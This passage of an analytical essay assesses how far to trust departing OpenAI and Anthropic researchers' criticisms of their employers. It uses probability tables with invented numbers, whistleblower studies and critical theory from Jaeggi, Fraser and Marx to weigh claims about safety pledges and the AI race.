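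Each witness also saw only part of the company. In the fraud lawsuits, employees' jobs matched the specific allegations they supported. Readers can check resignation statements for the same match. Leike knew how much compute his team received, but not necessarily how every other group used its share. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, which similarly limits his testimony.

### Agreement and repetition

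Many former OpenAI employees made similar complaints, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they worked together and in several cases signed the same letters. If ten people learned of a problem from one colleague, only that colleague is a witness to it. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, which makes a campaign unlikely but does not rule out shared opinions. Saunders and Aschenbrenner, who both criticised OpenAI's security, had been on the same team. Toner, Sutskever and Murati are a better example of independent agreement, since they held very different positions and all testified about Altman's honesty.

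Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, three safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic, support Coxon's account of what people there believe. Benton called it "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fear extends beyond the leading companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. These answers show that the belief is widespread and probably sincere, but they are not evidence that any company broke a promise.

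Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's thread had 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to growing public hostility to data centres. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that the public had become more receptive to such warnings by September because the stakes of AI had risen.

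Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

### What a sacrifice proves

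A statement is better evidence if the speaker lost something by making it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company is neglecting its safety promises, and then a departing researcher accuses it of doing so.

If leavers lost nothing by accusing their former employer, perhaps 40 percent would accuse a negligent company and 20 percent would accuse a careful one, out of resentment or a wish for attention. An accusation would then be twice as likely if the company is negligent. The reader's starting odds of negligence were 3 to 7, and doubling them gives 6 to 7, or a 46 percent chance.

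If speaking costs the researcher most of their savings, far fewer people will do it, but the cost should discourage the resentful more than the seriously worried. If 5 percent of those leaving a negligent company would still accuse it, compared with only 0.5 percent of those leaving a careful one, an accusation multiplies the odds of negligence by ten. The odds become 30 to 7, a probability of 81 percent.

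| What the reader learns (invented numbers) | Chance if the company is negligent | Chance if it is careful | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free accusation | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| A costly accusation | 5% | 0.5% | 81% |
| A costly accusation, where sincere mistakes are common | 5% | 2% | 52% |
| Silence, when speaking is free | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| Silence, when speaking is costly | 95% | 99.5% | 29% |

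The third row shows the main weakness of this kind of evidence. People will make sacrifices for false beliefs, so a large sacrifice screens out insincerity but not error. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI is very good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right about how the company would behave around the time of AGI, which he could only predict.

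The last two rows cover people who said nothing. Their silence should reassure the reader a little if they could have criticised the company without penalty, but if criticism carried a heavy penalty, silence lowers the estimate only from 30 to 29 percent. So until May 2024, OpenAI could not reasonably have cited the small number of public critics in its defence.

A legal penalty for lying can be more useful than a personal sacrifice because it applies only to false statements. Saunders would have faced such a penalty for lying to the Senate, as would the witnesses in Musk's case for lying in court. The threat of a penalty does not prevent honest mistakes, however.

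### How often are whistleblowers right?

Most of the research on this question concerns financial misconduct and ordinary workplace complaints. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to companies, found that public companies in North America substantiated 42 percent of internal reports, compared with 45 percent in Europe. Failing to substantiate a report does not show that it is false, and a company investigating itself may not have tried very hard.

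According to POGO, the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde found that whistleblowers' tips typically concerned companies that were significantly more likely to have misreported their finances beforehand. He acknowledged that some of the cases were inconsequential.

*Do Meritless Whistleblower Claims Hurt Companies and Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study by Yangyang Fan, Gilles Hilary and Mark Ma of complaints filed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act between 2010 and 2016. The researchers used the SEC's decision to accept or reject each claim as a measure of its merit. Valid claims were associated with a fall in the company's value, while meritless ones had no significant effect. But boards and auditors watched a company more closely even after a meritless claim, and such companies were later less likely to have to correct their accounts. Managers, however, put less effort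 into other important work.

These results do not show how often AI researchers' warnings are right. In accounting, a regulator or a corrected set of accounts may eventually show who was right, but nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence. Hotline reports also differ from public statements by named experts. The findings do suggest that it would be a mistake either to dismiss such people as disgruntled or to believe them automatically, and that a mistaken warning can be useful if it makes directors look harder.

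Applying these tests to the main accusations gives quite different results for each:

| Claim | Could the witnesses see it? | Support from elsewhere | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened people's vested equity | Yes, they received the letters | Company documents and Altman's apology | Established |
| The Superalignment team got far less compute than the pledge suggested | Yes | Several anonymous sources, and no competing figure from OpenAI | Very likely |
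| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Yes | Aschenbrenner's similar complaint about security | Likely |
| Senior staff at Anthropic fear human extinction | Mostly | Three current researchers | Very likely |
| OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Partly | Similar complaints from colleagues | Plausible, but a matter of judgement |
| Anthropic's participation makes disaster more likely | No | None that settles it | An argument, not testimony |

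Coxon's experience at two companies gives him some insight into how rivals react to each other. But he cannot have seen what the race would look like without Anthropic, so his argument has to be judged on its merits, like anyone else's.

### Who decides what the mission means?

A company can accept every fact in the testimony and still say it has been faithful to its mission. Leike and Altman both wanted AGI to benefit humanity but disagreed about how far releasing products served that aim. The mission's wording is compatible with both views.

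*Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024) presents a general version of this problem as a challenge to Jaeggi's method. In some social practices, the people at the bottom have no say in interpreting what the practice is for. A critic who appeals to the practice's own values is then relying on the definitions of the people in charge. AI researchers are hardly an oppressed group, but humanity, the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's work, has no direct say in what counts as a benefit. OpenAI's leaders decide that, and employees who disagree can argue or leave.

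Still, a company cannot make its mission statement mean anything it likes, especially after explaining it. Altman told Congress that nonprofit control helped keep OpenAI focused on its mission, which made it awkward to argue two years later that the mission would be fine without that control. Outsiders sometimes have the authority to interpret the mission too. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, for example, did not have to accept OpenAI's view of what its charitable purpose allowed.

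The objection therefore works well against critics who cite only the mission. It is weaker against those who can cite a more specific commitment, though even the promise of 20 percent of compute could be read in several ways.

### Lowering the standard

As Stahl's objection implies, a company can also avoid the criticism by promising less. OpenAI promised less in its tax filing, and Anthropic scaled back its pledge to halt. These changes made both companies harder to accuse of inconsistency, whether or not they became safer.

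Criticism of this kind also creates a perverse incentive, because it falls hardest on the company that promised most. Executives may well conclude that it is safer to promise nothing after seeing Anthropic receive a great deal of criticism for weakening a pledge that many of its competitors had never made.

But people sometimes have good reason to lower a standard. Jaeggi thinks critics should measure the norm against reality as well as reality against the norm (Susen, 2022, *Between forms of life and immanent criticism*). By trying to keep a promise, people sometimes learn that it was a bad way to achieve their purpose. Anthropic defends its new policy roughly by saying that it learned this about stopping alone.

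A fair test is whether the new standard serves the old purpose better. The October 2025 conditions restore part of what OpenAI removed from its tax filing, but only for decisions on safety and security. Anthropic's original pledge was meant to prevent its own models from causing a catastrophe. The new version serves that purpose only if Anthropic reduces the overall danger by continuing, which Coxon disputes.

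Some company statements are harder to water down. In September Nolan pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, would have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. A company can quickly drop a voluntary pledge, but it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about a serious danger. Disclosure would give critics an account of the danger that each company had a legal reason to get right, though it would not oblige either company to be careful.

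### Critics who would not build AGI at all

Most of the departing researchers accepted that AGI was coming and asked how to make it safe. Some critics think the most important question is whether anyone can or should build it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that people who set out to build "safe AGI" have not seriously asked this. Engineers can test a system designed for a particular task, but Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test one with no defined purpose, so they consider the promise to make AGI safe empty.

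Ng, Li and LeCun objected for nearly the opposite reason. They thought the danger was overblown and, according to Goldman, said that laws based on it would stifle innovation and punish people who develop models instead of regulating how others use them. Their view that AGI was decades away looks much weaker two years later, now that AI has achieved the mathematical results Lambert mentions. Whom to regulate is still an open question.

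Gebru and Torres find no sign of what the philosopher Rachel Fraser calls transformative criticism, which asks an audience to adopt a new standard. In *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, Fraser (2023) contrasts it with reparative criticism, which appeals to standards the audience already holds. Her examples are two eighteenth-century feminists who both wanted women to be educated. Mary Wollstonecraft made the reparative argument that educated women would be better wives and mothers, while Olympe de Gouges made the transformative argument that women were men's equals. On this view, the researchers' criticism was reparative, like Wollstonecraft's, because they asked OpenAI to pursue its goal properly and did not question the goal itself.

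The best reply is that the researchers' argument was more likely to persuade their colleagues. Fraser says that a principle has "practical authority" for people who treat it as a reason to act, not just as something others might punish them for ignoring. Most of OpenAI's staff joined a company whose declared purpose was AGI, so an argument that nobody should build it would have given them few reasons they recognised. An argument about keeping the company's word at least had a chance. Wollstonecraft's argument did not prevent de Gouges from making hers, and outsiders who oppose AGI can use the researchers' evidence without sharing their hopes.

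The two kinds of criticism can also overlap. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can test such a system for safety, OpenAI cannot know whether it is fulfilling its mission, and it should accept this as a reason not to build AGI. In the letter to the attorneys general, the signatories made part of this argument when they argued that OpenAI must stop building AGI if building it gets in the way of the mission.

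### Competition as the cause

A Marxist would say that what surprised the researchers was predictable. OpenAI needed compute, which required investors, who expected returns, which required products. The leaders' character had little to do with it. Marx wrote in *Capital* that competition forced individual employers to impose long working hours, whatever their good or ill will. CTWG's *On the Falsity of Prevailing Ideas* attributes to the young Marx the related view that philosophers had done only half their job when they criticised ideas and left alone the conditions that produced them. On this view, asking OpenAI's staff to live up to the mission was pointless while the company's need for money stayed the same.

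*Re-thinking ideology* (Jaeggi, 2008) takes up Theodor Adorno's remark that ideologies are true and false at once. Adorno was a leading member of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who developed Marx's ideas from the 1920s on. Anthropic's reason for racing fits his description quite well. It is true that less careful companies would carry on without Anthropic, but the same belief also justifies a very valuable business. Kokotajlo told Goldman something similar about companies deciding that it is good for humanity if they win: "That's the conclusion that is incentivized."

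Much of this is convincing, especially as a criticism of Leike's appeal to his colleagues' conscience. But market competition does not explain everything the researchers complained about. Anthropic was competing in the same market as OpenAI and says it never made vested equity depend on not criticizing the company, so the market did not force OpenAI to do it. Races also happen without capitalist competition, as when the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. A government laboratory racing against China might well cut the same corners.

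Many of the departing employees had also noticed the problem. Brundage, Adler, Saunders and Coxon all blamed competition to some degree, and most of them asked for laws or agreements that would apply to every company. Marx himself recorded a precedent from 1863, when 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood, asked for a law to limit working hours, especially for children, because competition prevented them from doing so voluntarily. The firms still accepted capitalism but wanted a rule that would let each of them behave better without losing business to the others. *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar request in 2026.

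A more radical critic could answer that such rules only treat symptoms. Rachel Fraser quotes another philosopher, Nancy Fraser, who distinguishes "tinkering" with policy from a deep transformation of the social order. This distinction is less helpful for AI than it sounds, because a binding limit on how fast every company may improve its models would leave capitalism in place but remove much of the pressure the researchers described. It would also be a far bigger change for the companies than "tinkering" suggests.

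### Restoring a standard or transforming it

Jaeggi distinguishes two ways of criticising people by their own ideals, and Fraser illustrates the difference with a society that believes in meritocracy. An internal critic says birth still matters more than talent there, and the society should live up to its ideal. An immanent critic says it never could, because successful people pass their advantages on to their children, so rewarding talent in one generation produces inherited privilege in the next. Fraser calls such a norm structurally self-undermining, meaning that adopting it leads to violations of it.

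The internal critic wants to restore the agreement between the ideal and what people do. According to Jaeggi, whom Susen quotes, the immanent critic wants "to transform a contradictory and crisis-riven situation into something new". This usually means changing the ideal as well as the behaviour.

Leike's thread is a clear case of internal critique. He thought that OpenAI had the right mission but the wrong priorities, and that its staff could correct those priorities. His argument doesn't imply that a company trying to build AGI for everyone's benefit is bound to fail. He judged OpenAI by a standard it already professed, though it may be a little generous to say he wanted to restore that standard, since OpenAI had perhaps never met it.

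Coxon's argument has a different structure, because it implies that Anthropic's guiding idea is self-defeating. If each of several companies believes it is the most careful and hurries to stay ahead, they all have less time to be careful. Coxon told Axios that a company under that pressure may have to "skip steps in the oversight process".

OpenAI's Charter contained the same conflict, in which the company promised to stay at the leading edge but also expressed a fear of racing. Its offer to stop competing with a safer rival was an attempt to resolve that conflict.

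| | Leike, May 2024 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong? | OpenAI neglects its mission | Anthropic's strategy feeds the race it fears |
| Could the company fix it alone? | Yes, by changing its priorities | No |
| What should change? | OpenAI's conduct | The conditions under which all the companies work |
| What would count against the argument? | Evidence that OpenAI was putting enough resources into long-term safety | Evidence that Anthropic does not speed up its rivals |

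Coxon's argument fits the strong sense of immanent critique much better than Leike's does, but only if Anthropic does speed up the race. If Anthropic does not, its strategy does not undermine itself, and Coxon disagrees with it only about how much risk a company may take.

The two men's appeals were more alike than their arguments. Both addressed fellow researchers and appealed to their consciences. CTech quotes Coxon as asking them whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". But Leike wanted his colleagues to do their existing jobs with more gravity, which they could do while still taking part in the race, whereas Coxon wanted them to demand different conditions.

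Coxon's critique is also incomplete by Jaeggi's standard. An immanent critic is supposed to develop a better norm by understanding why the old one fails. Coxon suggested some remedies but did not work out a principle to replace Anthropic's. Pacing is a plausible candidate, since it keeps Anthropic's concern for safety but drops the assumption that one careful company can provide safety by staying ahead of its competitors.

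Fraser doubts that this method can work at all. She thinks nobody has fully specified how a critic gets from the failure of an old norm to the authority of a new one, and the AI race illustrates the difficulty. If racing for safety defeats itself, the companies could slow down together, or governments could take over the work or ban it permanently. The contradiction does not show which option is best. Choosing requires a view about how much risk is acceptable and who has the right to impose it on others.

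Coxon held such a view, since he thought a private company should not take this gamble on everyone's behalf. That principle would apply to Anthropic even if the company had never promised anything, because it is not based on Anthropic's policies.
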